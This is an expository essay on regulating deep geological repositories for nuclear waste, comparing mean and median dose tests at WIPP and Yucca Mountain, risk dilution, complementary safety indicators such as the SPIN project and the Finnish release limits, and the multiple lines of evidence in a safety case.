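Each set of input values gives a different curve, so lack of knowledge about the inputs produces a family of curves. *Results of performance assessments*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the WIPP applicant to display the full range of curves and show, with at least 95% statistical confidence, that the mean of the family passes the test. Individual curves may fail. If nine curves in ten show a 6% chance of exceeding R = 1 and the tenth shows 15%, the mean is 6.9%, well under the ceiling. The applicant must still display the tenth curve, so anyone can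 see the 15% result.

The same rule also controls how many curves the applicant must generate. At R = 1 and at R = 10, the highest curve in the sample must have at least a 95% chance of lying above the 99th percentile of all the curves the method could produce. Each randomly drawn curve has a 99% chance of falling at or below that percentile. The chance that all n curves do so is 0.99ⁿ, so at each of the two points the applicant needs:

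1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.07

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 299. It depends only on the percentile and the confidence level, so it is the same for simple and complicated models.

A sample of 299 protects against sampling error but not against badly chosen input ranges, because every curve is calculated from the ranges the analysts supplied.

The Yucca Mountain rule limits only the mean dose and has no ceiling like the one at R = 10, so it allows a much larger chance of a very bad result. Suppose one run in ten gives 10 mSv a year and the other nine give nothing. The mean is 1 mSv a year, which just meets the later limit despite a 10% chance of a dose ten times as high. At WIPP, the chance of a release ten times the limit must be less than 0.1%. Dose and release are different quantities, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but EPA clearly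 controlled unlikely bad outcomes more tightly in its general standards.

### How the mean and the median give opposite verdicts

Half the runs give results above the median and half below. In a symmetrical distribution, the median equals the mean. The distribution of calculated doses is usually far from symmetrical, because a repository model multiplies many uncertain factors together and a few runs combine several high values.

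A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the doses form a bell curve, often describes such results fairly well. Suppose the annual dose at some future time has a median of 0.2 mSv, and the natural logarithm of the dose has a standard deviation, σ, of 2. The mean is:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) = 0.2 × e² = 1.48 mSv

Against a limit of 1 mSv, the results look like this:

| Statistic | Annual dose | Verdict |
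|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.2 mSv | Passes |
| Mean | 1.48 mSv | Fails |
| 95th percentile | 5.4 mSv | Fails |

The dose exceeds the 1 mSv limit in 21% of the runs. The median dose is a fifth of the limit and the mean is almost 50% above it, so whether these runs show compliance depends on which of the two is compared with the limit.

The mean is so much higher than the median because the worst 5% of the runs account for about 64% of it. If the doses in those runs were ten times as high, the mean would rise to about 10 mSv, while the median would stay at 0.2 mSv. The main argument for the median is that it does not depend on a few extreme runs that may be unrealistic, and the main argument for the mean is that it reflects them in case they are right.

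The mean is also hard to estimate because it depends on so few runs. With 300 runs from this distribution, the average typically differs from the true mean by about 0.6 mSv (the standard error). DOE and Nevada could each run the same model 300 times and get averages on opposite sides of the limit. This is a good reason to require a stated level of statistical confidence in the mean, as EPA did for WIPP. For Yucca Mountain, EPA left that decision to the NRC.

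The choice of statistic also affects what an applicant gains from further research. Suppose new experiments leave the median at 0.2 mSv but narrow the spread, so that σ falls from 2 to 1. The mean drops to 0.33 mSv and the repository now passes. Under a median test, the experiments would not have changed the verdict, so DOE would have had less reason to pay for them.

### EPA's median proposal and its withdrawal

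In 2005 EPA proposed to keep the mean for the first 10,000 years and to use the median from then to 1 million years, with a limit of 350 mrem (3.5 mSv) a year. EPA worried that a few very high results could make the mean unrepresentative, especially if DOE had added pessimistic assumptions to allow for uncertainty. It wanted a measure of "central tendency", close to where most of the results lie.

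EPA had noticed that the mean sometimes exceeded the 95th percentile in DOE's earlier assessments. This happens when a rare event causes nearly all the dose. If 97 runs out of 100 give no dose and the other three, in which a volcano erupts early, give 100 mSv, the mean is 3 mSv, while the median and the 95th percentile are both zero. No run gives a dose of 3 mSv, but the mean shows that a serious dose is possible, which the other two measures do not.

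The agency also considered the geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the doses. It rejected it partly because a dose of zero has no logarithm. Computer runs may also produce meaninglessly small doses, such as 10⁻²⁰ mrem, whose logarithms are so negative that no realistic high dose could balance them. A repository could then pass because of a few runs in which almost nothing escaped.

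Opponents attacked both the limit and the statistic. IEER's *EPA Proposed Rule on Repository for High-Level Radioactive Waste* (2005) objected that 350 mrem was three and a half times the highest dose that any human activity other than medicine was allowed to give the public. The campaign group NIRS pointed out that a limit on the median would allow half the doses to be higher than 350 mrem. It also warned that large numbers of people would receive such doses, but this misreads the calculation. The doses in the distribution belong to one hypothetical person in many possible futures. A median exactly at the limit would therefore mean an even chance that this person's dose exceeds it, which a regulator could also reasonably find unacceptable.

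The most detailed objections are in the State of Nevada's *2005 NV comments on Proposed 40 CFR 197* (2005). The state's legal argument was that Congress had required EPA's standards to be consistent with the National Academy of Sciences' advice, and the Academy's report recommended "that the mean values of calculations be the basis for comparison". EPA had claimed that the Academy did not specify a measure, and Nevada responded by quoting the recommendation and citing the page.

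Nevada also argued that a median test ignores how bad the bad results are. In its example, the repository would pass if 149 runs predicted that it would kill all the nearby residents and 151 predicted a dose below 350 mrem. In a second example, engineers test a city's levees against five storms, which cause 0, 1, 4, 45 and 650 deaths. The median is 4 deaths and the mean is 140, so engineers who looked only at the median might decide that the levees needed little work.

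Michael Thorne, one of Nevada's experts, added that the median has no well-defined relationship to harm. The usual assumption in radiation protection is that the chance of cancer rises in proportion to dose. If k is the risk per unit of dose, the expected risk across all the possible futures is:

expected risk = k × mean dose

No similar formula works for the median. By EPA's conversion, a dose of 1 mSv carries a 5.75 in 100,000 risk of fatal cancer. In the lognormal example, the mean of 1.48 mSv therefore gives an expected risk of 8.5 in 100,000 for each year of exposure. Using the median instead would give 1.2 in 100,000, about a seventh of the correct figure. So the mean is the right statistic if the limit is meant to cap the risk to a person, provided the model gives each possible future roughly the right probability.

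EPA's best reply was that DOE's analysts might have built pessimistic assumptions into their model, in which case its average would not be a true mean and would overstate the risk. Nevada denied that the model was pessimistic, and said that if it were, DOE should correct the model and EPA should leave the standard alone. Nevada's second point seems right. An assumption that doubles the dose in every run doubles the median as well as the mean, so switching to the median does not remove the overstatement. The median helps only when the pessimism affects a small share of the runs, and analysts can then examine those runs to see whether they are realistic.

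EPA returned to the mean in its final rule of 2008, calling this "straightforward and clearly consistent" with the Academy's recommendation. This mainly answered the legal objection and left open whether a few extreme runs could still distort the result. The NRC adopted the mean and the 100 mrem limit in March 2009. It had never intended to require the stricter 95th-percentile test.

### DOE's results beside the limits

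In 2005 the choice of statistic could have decided whether Yucca Mountain passed. EPA proposed a limit of 350 mrem a year on the median peak dose. By the State of Nevada's reading, DOE's model at that time gave a median of around 300 mrem and a mean of roughly 900 mrem, with 42% of the runs above 350 mrem. The repository would have narrowly passed EPA's proposed test, but it would have failed by a wide margin if the same limit had applied to the mean.

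Nevada accused EPA of setting the standard to fit DOE's model. EPA had said that it based the 350 mrem limit on the extra natural radiation that people receive in Colorado. The limit was close to DOE's median, but this does not show that EPA chose it for that reason, and the figures for DOE's model come from Nevada, the main opponent.

By the time EPA settled on 100 mrem and the mean, DOE's projections had changed. The Congressional Research Service reported that the mean dose in DOE's 2008 projection never exceeded 2 mrem a year, about an eighth of the limit for the first 10,000 years and a fiftieth of the limit after that. If DOE's results had the same lognormal shape as the example above, their 95th percentile would be about 7 mrem, so the repository would have passed even if EPA had applied the limits to the 95th percentile, a much harder test.

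The mean fell by a factor of about 450 between Nevada's reading of the model and DOE's application. Whatever DOE changed in its design and model over those three years mattered far more than the threefold difference between the mean and the median. The dispute over the statistic was still worthwhile, since the rule might have had to be applied to results like those of 2005. But the contentions about the model are much more likely to decide the outcome of the application DOE submitted, because with a mean of 2 mrem it would have passed under any choice of statistic.

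### How uncertainty about timing lowers the mean

With a mean test, uncertainty about the size of a dose usually counts against the applicant. Uncertainty about its timing usually helps.

Suppose analysts are sure that people near a repository will receive 1 mSv a year for 1,000 years, but they know only that this will happen at some time within a period of 100,000 years. The chance that any particular year falls within those 1,000 years is 1,000/100,000, or 1%. The mean dose for that year is:

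0.01 × 1 mSv = 0.01 mSv

Specialists call this risk dilution. If analysts become less sure of the timing and widen the possible period to a million years, the mean falls to 0.001 mSv, although the people who receive the dose are no better off. This can change whether a repository complies. A dose of 90 mSv a year, lasting 1,000 years at an unknown time within 100,000, gives a mean of 0.9 mSv a year. The repository would meet a limit of 1 mSv a year, even though about forty generations would certainly receive ninety times that limit.

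An alternative is to average the peak doses from all the histories. In the example, every history peaks at 90 mSv, so the average is 90 mSv and the repository fails. The NRC instead averages the histories year by year and takes the highest point of the mean curve. The argument for this method is that the peaks come at different times, so nobody would live through more than one, and averaging them overstates the risk to any single person.

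This is correct for a person chosen beforehand. Someone who will live in the year 50,000 has a 1% chance of being alive during the bad period, and the mean reflects that chance. But a regulator who wants to protect whoever turns out to be worst affected also needs to know that some people are certain to receive a dose far above the limit, which the mean does not show.

The year-by-year mean is easier to defend when the timing of container failure is random. If an earthquake is equally likely to break the containers in any century, every generation bears the same small risk, as people near a reactor do today. The mean is harder to defend when the timing depends on a poorly measured corrosion rate. The containers will then fail at a roughly fixed time, and the mean is low only because the analysts do not know when that is.

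This makes a wide range of inputs less cautious than it looks. Suppose tests suggest that the containers will last between 50,000 and 60,000 years, and a careful analyst raises the upper limit to 550,000 years in case the tests were wrong. The failures in different runs are then much further apart, so their peaks overlap less and the highest point of the mean curve may drop. DOE therefore needs to defend the whole width of a range, not just show that it includes the true value.

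The US rules do not guard against dilution through the statistic itself, but some of their other provisions prevent it in particular cases:

- In the drilling test, DOE must assume that the drilling happens, and at a set time. It calculates the dose that would follow without averaging over all the years in which someone might drill.
- DOE may hold the climate constant after 10,000 years, so wet periods do not fall at different times in different runs.
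- The WIPP test adds up all the releases over 10,000 years, so a release counts in full whenever it happens within that period.

EPA gave other reasons for the drilling test and the constant climate, and neither helps with the timing of container failures.

In 2004, French and Belgian regulators suggested a more general approach, which separates the likely course of events from less likely ones, such as an early failure of the containers. The applicant would compare the dose from the likely course with the dose constraint, and the regulator would judge the others case by case. A high dose from an early failure would then stay visible, because the analysts would not average it with the runs in which the containers last. Dilution could still occur within a single scenario, though, unless the analysts also fixed the date of the failure or reported the peak doses.

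Sweden had set a limit on risk, so the problem could arise there too. Its regulators commissioned *Formulation and Presentation of Risk Assessments to Address Risk Targets* (Wilmot, 2002) as a first step towards agreeing what an applicant should submit. In Britain, the Environment Agency looked into judging the whole profile of doses and their probabilities rather than a single expected value.

Reporting scenarios separately makes the regulator's decision harder. A regulator can compare a mean dose directly with the limit. But if an applicant reports 0.05 mSv for the likely course of events and 20 mSv for an early failure with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the regulator cannot decide whether that is acceptable from a dose limit alone.

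## Safety indicators other than dose

The last steps of a dose calculation, from the well to a person, depend on assumptions about people. Analysts can also stop before those steps, report how much radioactivity leaves the rock in a year or how much a cubic metre of groundwater contains, and compare the figure with natural levels. Specialists call these quantities complementary indicators because regulators use them to supplement dose.

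The same contaminated water can give very different calculated doses, depending on what analysts assume about the people exposed to it. In *Testing of Safety and Performance Indicators (SPIN)*, a European project, Becker, Buhmann and colleagues (2002) recalculated four national assessments of repositories in granite, from Spain, Germany, Switzerland and Finland. Each assessment uses conversion factors to turn the concentration of every important radioactive substance in water into a yearly dose. The Swiss factor for iodine-129 is about 20 times the Finnish one, and the German factor for tin-126 is about 3,500 times the Finnish one. The Finnish analysts counted only the 500 litres of water a person might drink in a year, while the Swiss also counted food, dust and external radiation.

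Calculating concentrations and flows in the rock does not require these factors. According to the IAEA's *Safety indicators for the safety assessment of radioactive waste disposal* (2003), the main benefit of these indicators is that most of them leave out the surface environment, where uncertainty is hardest to reduce.

### What each indicator measures

Becker and colleagues distinguish safety indicators from performance indicators. A safety indicator measures the safety of the whole repository, includes every radioactive substance, and has a safety-related reference value. A performance indicator may cover a single barrier or a single substance. For example, a container life of 1,000 years is a performance indicator, and it is evidence of safety only if someone also calculates how much the waste will have decayed by then.

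Analysts measure radioactivity in becquerels (Bq), or decays per second. But a becquerel of plutonium-239 does about 400 times as much harm, if swallowed, as a becquerel of technetium-99. To add different substances together, analysts multiply the activity of each by D, the dose from swallowing one becquerel of it. The result is called radiotoxicity, and its unit is the sievert (Sv). The main indicators are:

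- Radiotoxicity of the waste, Σ (aᵢ × Dᵢ), where aᵢ is the activity of substance i in the repository. This is the total dose if people somehow swallowed all the waste.
- Concentration in water, Σ (cᵢ × Dᵢ), where cᵢ is the activity of substance i in a cubic metre. This is the dose from drinking the whole cubic metre.
- Flow out of a barrier, Σ (sᵢ × Dᵢ), where sᵢ is the activity of substance i that crosses the barrier's outer edge in a year. It counts as a safety indicator only at the edge of the last barrier, where radioactivity leaves the rock.
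- Share contained, the amount still inside a barrier divided by the amount originally placed in the repository.
- Barrier condition, a physical property that a barrier must keep in order to work, such as a minimum thickness of metal.

Radiotoxicity shows how dangerous the waste is in itself and how quickly that danger falls. In the three assessments of spent fuel, it drops more than a thousandfold between 100 years and 10 million years. It does not show what will escape from the repository. In the Finnish fuel, the plutonium-239 in each tonne has a radiotoxicity of about 3.3 million Sv at closure, compared with only about 140 Sv for the iodine-129. Yet iodine-129 gives the highest calculated dose because it moves much more easily.

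Some developers compare the waste with uranium ore or another natural material. The crossover time is the time the waste takes to decay to the radiotoxicity of that material. If the containers are expected to last longer than that, the developer can argue that anything released later will be no more hazardous than material that occurs naturally in the ground. The IAEA cautions that published crossover times differ by several orders of magnitude even for similar waste, because analysts have chosen different natural materials and different measures of hazard.

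A comparison can give opposite impressions depending on the measure used. In an example from the IAEA, a repository lies 800 metres down in granite and covers 5 square kilometres. The granite above it contains about 110 million kilograms of uranium, while the repository Sweden was planning would hold about 8 million kilograms of spent fuel. The fuel would have less than a tenth of the uranium's mass, but its activity at closure would be about 40,000 times that of the uranium-238 in the granite. The IAEA still thinks the comparison of mass can help people who know nothing about becquerels, provided nobody presents it as evidence of safety.

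### From the 1994 proposal to the SPIN tests

Part 60's limits on container life and groundwater travel time already used indicators of this sort. A group of specialists made the broader case for them in the IAEA's *Safety indicators in different time frames* (1994). They ordered the possible indicators from flow through the barriers to flow out of the rock, concentration in the environment, dose and finally risk. Each step includes more processes and so adds uncertainty, but brings the result closer to the harm regulators want to prevent.

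Because of this trade-off, the group did not recommend simply choosing the indicator with the least uncertainty. Flow through an engineered barrier comes early in the sequence, but the group thought it was difficult to link directly to safety and worried that it could draw attention away from the repository as a whole. Groundwater travel time has a similar weakness. In the Finnish assessment that SPIN used, water crosses 600 metres of rock in 25 years. Many dissolved substances take far longer because they stick to minerals or diffuse into still water in the pores beside the fractures. A regulator who looked only at the water's travel time would greatly underestimate how much the rock slows these substances.

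By 2003 there was still no international agreement on how to use the indicators. SPIN had meanwhile tested seven safety indicators and fourteen performance indicators on its four assessments, and Becker and colleagues recommended three of the safety indicators:

| Indicator | Reference value | Range of highest results | Most useful period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 0.1 to 0.3 mSv a year | 0.000001 to 0.01 mSv a year | First several thousand years |
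| Concentration in water | 2 × 10⁻⁵ Sv per cubic metre | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ Sv per cubic metre | Middle period |
| Flow out of the rock | 60 Sv a year | 0.00033 to 1.6 Sv a year | Late period |

The lowest value in each range comes from Finland, where analysts modelled a single defective container rather than a whole repository. The reference values for dose came from national limits, and those for the other two indicators came from measurements and estimates of natural radioactivity in granite regions.

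The recommended period for each indicator depends on the assumptions it requires. Dose requires all the assumptions about people, including their diet and habits, which analysts can defend best for the near future. Concentration doesn't depend on diet or habits, but it does depend on how much water dilutes the release. The flow of radionuclides out of the rock depends on none of these. Becker and colleagues advised calculating all three indicators for every period and changing only how much emphasis each receives, so a high dose in the year 300,000 would still appear in the results.

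They rejected the other four safety indicators for general use. Two were running totals of everything released. The only reference value available for these was 60 Sv multiplied by the number of years, and nobody could say what such a total meant for safety. The other two compared each substance with its own reference level, such as its natural level, but many of the substances in spent fuel hardly occur in nature, so there was often no reference level to use.

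The performance indicators showed why the doses were low. Most of the radiotoxicity that left the waste stayed in or near the containers for 10 million years. In the Spanish and German results, much of what crossed the clay buffer was radium-226, which has a half-life of 1,600 years and decayed in the first few metres of rock. But the buffer and the rock held back almost no iodine-129, so at any time nearly all of it was either still in the fuel or already in the environment. The calculated dose alone would not have shown that a developer who wanted to reduce the iodine dose would gain little from a thicker buffer and much more from fuel that dissolves slowly.

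SPIN covered only granite. A second European project, PAMINA, continued the work, and researchers also studied other rocks. GRS's *Safety and Performance indicators for repositories in clay and salt formations* came out of a German research project that ran from 2004 to 2008. For clay, *Testing Safety and Performance Indicators for a Geological Repository*, from the Belgian nuclear research centre SCK•CEN, describes further indicators that measure how much each safety function contributes to confining the waste. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2012) then published a status report on indicators, mainly to make developers and reviewers more aware of how they could use indicators in a safety case.

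### Release limits in Finland and Germany

Finland made the release of radioactive substances from the rock a legal test for the later period, when its dose limit no longer applies. Its nuclear regulator, STUK, set yearly limits for each long-lived substance in its 2001 guide YVL 8.4, which guide YVL D.5 has since replaced. The 2001 limits ranged from 0.03 GBq a year (1 GBq is a billion becquerels) for radium, plutonium and similar substances to 100 GBq a year for palladium-107.

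A repository also had to pass a combined test. As at WIPP, analysts add up the fractions of the limits, but they use yearly releases, and the total must stay below 1. With the 2001 limits and some invented releases, the sum looks like this:

| Substance | Limit (GBq a year) | Release (GBq a year) | Fraction of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radium-226 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.5 |
| Carbon-14 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
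| Iodine-129 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Caesium-135 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 1.1 |

Every substance is within its own limit, but the repository fails because the releases, each expressed as a fraction of its limit, add up to more than 1. Without this combined test, a repository could pass while releasing twenty substances, each at just under its limit.

The guide let the developer average releases over up to 1,000 years. Suppose 50 GBq of iodine-129 escapes in a single decade and none in the next 990 years. The release during that decade is 5 GBq a year, fifty times the limit. The average over 1,000 years is 0.05 GBq a year, half the limit, but averaging would not protect the people living there during that decade.

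The limits also depend on assumptions about people, because STUK derived them partly from models of how people might live near the site in the future, as well as from natural flows of radioactivity. For iodine-129, the connection with dose is easy to see. If 0.1 GBq dissolved in 100,000 cubic metres of water, the volume in the Finnish assessment, someone who drank 500 litres a year would receive about 0.055 mSv, roughly half of Finland's dose limit for the earlier period. The same calculation for carbon-14 gives less than 0.001 mSv, so STUK presumably allowed for other routes as well, such as food. The main advantage of the Finnish approach is that the regulator settles these assumptions once, in public, so the developer and its opponents do not have to argue about them in every application.

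A limit derived in this way is hard to use elsewhere. When Becker and colleagues applied the 2001 limits to all four assessments, the result for the German repository exceeded 1, although its calculated dose was far below Germany's limit. They attributed this to the limits, which STUK had written for conditions at the Finnish site.

Germany's 2020 safety ordinance instead limits the share of the waste that may escape from the barriers meant to contain it, both in total over the assessment period and in any single year. The limit on the total rules out a slow leak that adds up indefinitely, but on its own it would allow the entire permitted amount to escape at once, so the yearly limit is also needed.

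A limit on the share of the waste that may escape needs no model of wells or diets, and it directly rewards a developer for containing the waste. But equal shares can differ greatly in danger. A tonne of the Finnish fuel, for example, contains only about 200 grams of iodine-129, or 0.02% of its mass. If a regulator measured the share by mass, a repository could release all its iodine-129, the substance that matters most for dose, and still be credited with keeping 99.98% of its waste. The permitted share therefore has to be very small, or the regulator has to check the dose as well.

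### Sweden's barrier conditions

Swedish analysts also set conditions for individual barriers. Sweden plans to put spent fuel in copper canisters surrounded by bentonite clay. The copper keeps water away from the fuel as long as no hole goes through it, so the condition is that the copper's minimum thickness must stay above zero.

If the shell is 50 millimetres thick and corrosion removes 1 millimetre every 100,000 years, 40 millimetres are left after a million years and the condition still holds. Suppose instead that groundwater has washed away some of the clay around one canister, and more corrosive substances reach the copper there. If corrosion runs ten times as fast, it will penetrate the shell after 500,000 years.

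In that case, the analysts treat the canister as open from the year 500,000, calculate how much radioactivity escapes from it, and add the result to the dose. They must also check whether the cause of the clay damage could affect other canisters. They use a broken condition to identify which failures to follow further. The repository does not automatically fail, because the regulator still judges it as a whole. The Swedish conditions are therefore less rigid than Part 60's separate limits, which a repository had to meet whatever its dose.

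The clay buffer must also meet certain conditions, including one on its density. If it becomes too loose, water and microbes can move through it more easily, and if it is too dense, it passes more of an earthquake's force to the canister. The IAEA lists buffer density as a performance indicator and notes that either the regulator or the developer may set the required value.

The conditions are useful because specialists can investigate each one directly. A corrosion chemist can estimate how quickly copper thins in salty water without knowing anything about farming. But a result of pass or fail doesn't show the margin. A canister with 1 millimetre of copper left passes, as does one with 40, although a small error in the corrosion rate would matter far more for the first. The remaining thickness should therefore be reported too.

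### Why natural levels are an uncertain yardstick

Natural reference values can be criticised because natural concentrations vary widely. In the Finnish deep groundwater used for SPIN, uranium ranged from less than 0.01 to 643 micrograms per litre, with a median of 0.68. Becker and colleagues averaged results from Finland, Switzerland and the Czech Republic to get their reference concentration, and thought the true range probably extended at least a factor of ten above and below this value. They offered the figure only for testing the indicators, not for regulation.

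The reference flow depends on a further choice. Researchers cannot measure natural flows directly, so they estimate them from concentrations and the speed of groundwater, then multiply by an area. SPIN's 60 Sv a year is for 200 square kilometres. For an area of 5 square kilometres, like that of the repository in the IAEA's example, the reference flow would be:

60 × 5/200 = 1.5 Sv a year

The highest flow in both the Spanish and the German assessments was 1.6 Sv a year, which is far below the natural flow from the larger area but slightly above that from the smaller one.

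The IAEA suggests using the river catchment around the site, typically some hundreds of square kilometres, partly because local people regard that area as their own. The choice also has some physical basis, because a catchment collects both the natural radioactivity and whatever the repository releases. But contaminated groundwater might surface in one small valley, and a comparison with the whole catchment would not help the people living there.

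Natural radioactivity can also be harmful. Drinking 2 litres a day of water at SPIN's reference concentration gives a dose of about 0.015 mSv a year, well below any of the national limits. The Finnish sample with 643 micrograms of uranium per litre would give about 14 mSv a year if all of uranium's decay products were present in proportion, as SPIN assumed for simplicity. That is fourteen times the ICRP's limit for the public. A developer who compared a repository with that water could describe a serious release as within the natural range.

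When a repository's releases are compared with natural radioactivity, the IAEA recommends showing the full range of natural concentrations, both locally and elsewhere, with drinking-water standards marked on the same graph. It considers the comparison convincing only with evidence that the highest natural levels do not harm local people. It also warns against using the comparison to choose sites, because a naturally radioactive region would then seem a better place for a leaky repository, even though the extra radioactivity would be just as dangerous there as anywhere else.

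With those precautions, the comparison can show that a repository would add very little to the radioactivity people already live with. It is most convincing when the release is a small fraction of an ordinary natural level. In the Spanish assessment, the peak concentration was 8% of the reference value. If the true reference value were ten times lower, the repository would add almost as much radioactivity to the water as nature does, and the argument would be much weaker. The dose from drinking the water would still be only about 0.001 mSv a year.

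### Indicators from the same model

A more serious difficulty is that most of these indicators come out of the same computer runs as the dose. For a single substance, the concentration is roughly F / V, where F is the flow out of the rock and V is the volume of water that dilutes it in a year. The dose follows from the same two numbers:

dose = B × F / V

The conversion factor B contains the assumptions about people. In the Finnish assessment, the dose was the concentration multiplied by the half cubic metre of water that a person drinks. If the analysts have underestimated F tenfold, the flow, the concentration and the dose are all ten times too low, and a repository can wrongly pass all three tests because of one mistake, as it could under Part 60's separate limits. The specialists who proposed the indicators knew this, and the IAEA noted in 1994 that uncertainty about the barriers and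 the rock affects almost every safety indicator.

The indicators can still show what a low dose depends on. The Spanish and German repositories had the same peak flow of radiotoxicity out of the rock, 1.6 Sv a year. The Spanish analysts assumed that 1 million cubic metres of water a year would dilute it, and the Germans assumed 8 million, so the peak concentration in the German analysis was one-eighth as high. The peak doses were still similar, because the German analysts assumed that a given concentration would usually expose people to more radiation. These different assumptions are not apparent from the doses alone. A regulator who also has the flows and concentrations can ask whether the 8 million cubic metres of water a year will still be there in 100,000 years.

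Some indicators also rest on evidence from outside the dose model. The IAEA gives the example of very old groundwater, which suggests that water in the rock moves extremely slowly. Water that has been beside the planned tunnels for a million years would support a low value of F even if the flow model has faults. But if chemists find water that fell as rain a few decades ago, the developer has to explain how it got there before anyone relies on the model's value of F.

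## Multiple lines of argument in the safety case

The age of groundwater is one of many kinds of evidence that come from outside the dose model. Under international guidance, a developer should gather as much of this evidence as it can and present it alongside the calculated doses in the safety case. A line of argument is a body of evidence and reasoning that supports a safety claim at least partly on its own. The guidance leaves regulators to decide how much weight to give each one.

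### What the international definitions ask for

In its 2004 definition, the Nuclear Energy Agency expected a safety case to quantify and support the claim that a repository is safe. It compared the safety case to a legal case, in which lawyers present several lines of evidence and someone has to judge the quality of each, and argued that several lines together can make up for shortcomings in any one. The comparison is imperfect because a safety case has one author, usually the developer, rather than the two opposing sides of a trial.

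The developer ends its safety case with a statement of confidence, its own judgement that the evidence is good enough for the next decision. The agency did not ask for proof. The developer should also list the open questions and explain how it will deal with them. There may be many early in a project, but by the time the developer applies for a licence, it should have dealt with any that could undermine safety. Regulators and the public then decide whether they share the developer's confidence.

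When the Nuclear Energy Agency revised its text in 2013, it reported that the role of modelling had become "more balanced with other lines of evidence". It described model results as illustrations of how a repository might perform, and said that using several arguments avoids relying too heavily on one. This was a change of emphasis, since in both versions the agency expected calculated dose or risk to feature prominently in any safety case submitted to a regulator.

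The 2013 revision also shortened the list of supporting arguments. It dropped the 2004 text's category of general evidence for deep disposal, such as the great age of many uranium deposits, though it kept uranium deposits as an example. It concentrated instead on the quality of the particular site and design and on the developer's plans for handling uncertainty. This makes sense because a developer applying for a licence has to defend one site, and general evidence for deep disposal does little to show that the rock there is suitable.

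The IAEA's 2011 safety requirements, known as SSR-5, define a safety case in similar terms. They require the operator to acknowledge unresolved uncertainties, explain how much they matter and say how it will manage them. The IAEA's *The Safety Case and Safety Assessment for the Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (2012), known as SSG-23, recommends ways to meet those requirements. It extends the evidence to "administrative and managerial" arguments, such as those about how the operator checks its own work.

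SSR-5 requires "reasonable assurance" that future doses will stay within the constraint. EPA rejected that term for Yucca Mountain, but the IAEA uses it without requiring worst-case calculations or certainty. This is further evidence that the choice between "reasonable assurance" and "reasonable expectation" matters less than how a regulator applies the term.

The IAEA differs from the American rules on whether a calculated dose can decide if a repository is accepted. Under the IAEA's approach, a repository must meet other requirements besides the dose constraint, such as having several safety functions, and it need not be rejected if the calculated dose exceeds the constraint in some unlikely circumstances.

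### Experiments

Experiments give the most direct evidence of how materials behave. In 1997 researchers at the Grimsel underground laboratory in Switzerland switched on two heaters the size of waste containers, which they had buried in bentonite clay inside a granite tunnel. They wanted to see how heat and water move through the clay together. They dug out the first heater after about five years and the second after eighteen. An experiment like this can show whether a model correctly describes how the clay buffer behaves early on.

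Analysts have to extrapolate to say anything about later periods, which works much better for some processes than for others. The Nuclear Energy Agency gives radioactive decay and corrosion as examples. Physicists who have measured the half-life of plutonium-239 over a few years can rely on that value for 100,000 years, because heat, pressure and chemistry have practically no effect on the half-life. Corrosion depends on all three, so a metallurgist who extrapolates a corrosion rate must also show that conditions underground will stay within the range tested in the laboratory.

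Old mines sometimes provide evidence over longer periods. Researchers in Germany examined the damaged rock around a 90-year-old tunnel in a salt mine and found that the cracks were sealing as the salt crept inwards. Ninety years is five times the length of the Grimsel experiment, but the tunnel was not a controlled test and the finding applies only to salt.

### Natural analogues

Some natural systems have lasted far longer than any repository will have to. The Cigar Lake uranium deposit in Saskatchewan, Canada, lies about 430 metres down in wet sandstone and is around 1.3 billion years old. Clay surrounds the ore, and geologists have found no chemical or radioactive trace of it at the surface. The ore's main mineral is a uranium oxide very similar to spent fuel. The deposit therefore shows that such material can stay in place for more than a thousand times the million years in EPA's rule,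 even when surrounded by groundwater.

It shows this only for water that contains almost no oxygen. The tunnels at Yucca Mountain would lie above the water table, where air could reach the waste and make its uranium dioxide break down much faster. Peña Blanca in Mexico is a better comparison for that site because its uranium ore lies in volcanic tuff above the water table. Much of the original uranium oxide there has turned into other minerals.

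Cigar Lake has also never contained a metal canister or a large stock of fission products. Geologists can study only the deposits that survived. If nine out of ten similar deposits had dissolved long ago, the tenth would look as impressive as Cigar Lake does now. One deposit therefore proves that long containment is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that long containment is likely.

The Oklo deposit in Gabon comes closer to real nuclear waste. About two billion years ago, natural uranium still contained enough uranium-235 for a chain reaction to start in the ore. The reaction ran on and off for hundreds of thousands of years and produced plutonium and fission products like those in spent fuel. The plutonium largely stayed where it had formed until it decayed, and so did many of the fission products. But most of the iodine and the gases escaped.

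This agrees well with the dose models, in which plutonium stays close to the waste and iodine-129 causes the highest dose. Analysts can't derive a rate from it to use in a model, because nobody knows how much water flowed through the ore two billion years ago or exactly when the iodine left.

### The history of the site

Analogues are usually at other sites, so developers also look for evidence of their own site's history. At the Gorleben salt dome in Germany, researchers studied small pockets of brine and gas trapped in the salt and measured how its bromine content changed with depth. They concluded that the inner salt had not been in contact with outside water since it formed more than 200 million years ago. They also found that groundwater dissolves less than 40 metres of the dome in a million years. A repository under 400 metres of salt would therefore lose less than a tenth of that cover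 over the million-year period in EPA's rule.

A site's history shows how it behaved without a repository, but a repository's tunnels create new paths for water and its waste heats the rock. The Gorleben researchers had some evidence about heat, because molten basalt had once intruded into another salt formation and done little damage, but they had no natural example of how several kilometres of tunnels affect a salt dome.

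Good evidence about one barrier can also distract from the others. In 2020 the company running Germany's search for a site excluded Gorleben, partly because of weaknesses in the rock above the salt. The site could be a poor choice even if the findings about the inner salt were entirely correct.

### Hand calculations and alternative models

The IAEA recommends simple "scoping" calculations as a check on complex models. One useful type is the mass balance, in which the analyst works out how much damage a reaction can do before it runs out of material. Suppose 100 moles of oxygen, roughly the amount in 12 cubic metres of air, stay trapped around a copper canister when the crew seals the tunnel. Each mole of oxygen can react with four moles of copper. If the attack is even, the depth of copper lost is:

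d = 4 × n × v / A

Here n is the number of moles of oxygen, v is the volume of a mole of copper (7.1 cubic centimetres) and A is the surface area of the canister, assumed to be 17 square metres. The corrosion depth is about 0.17 millimetres, out of a shell 50 millimetres thick. A reader can check this in a minute without a computer model.

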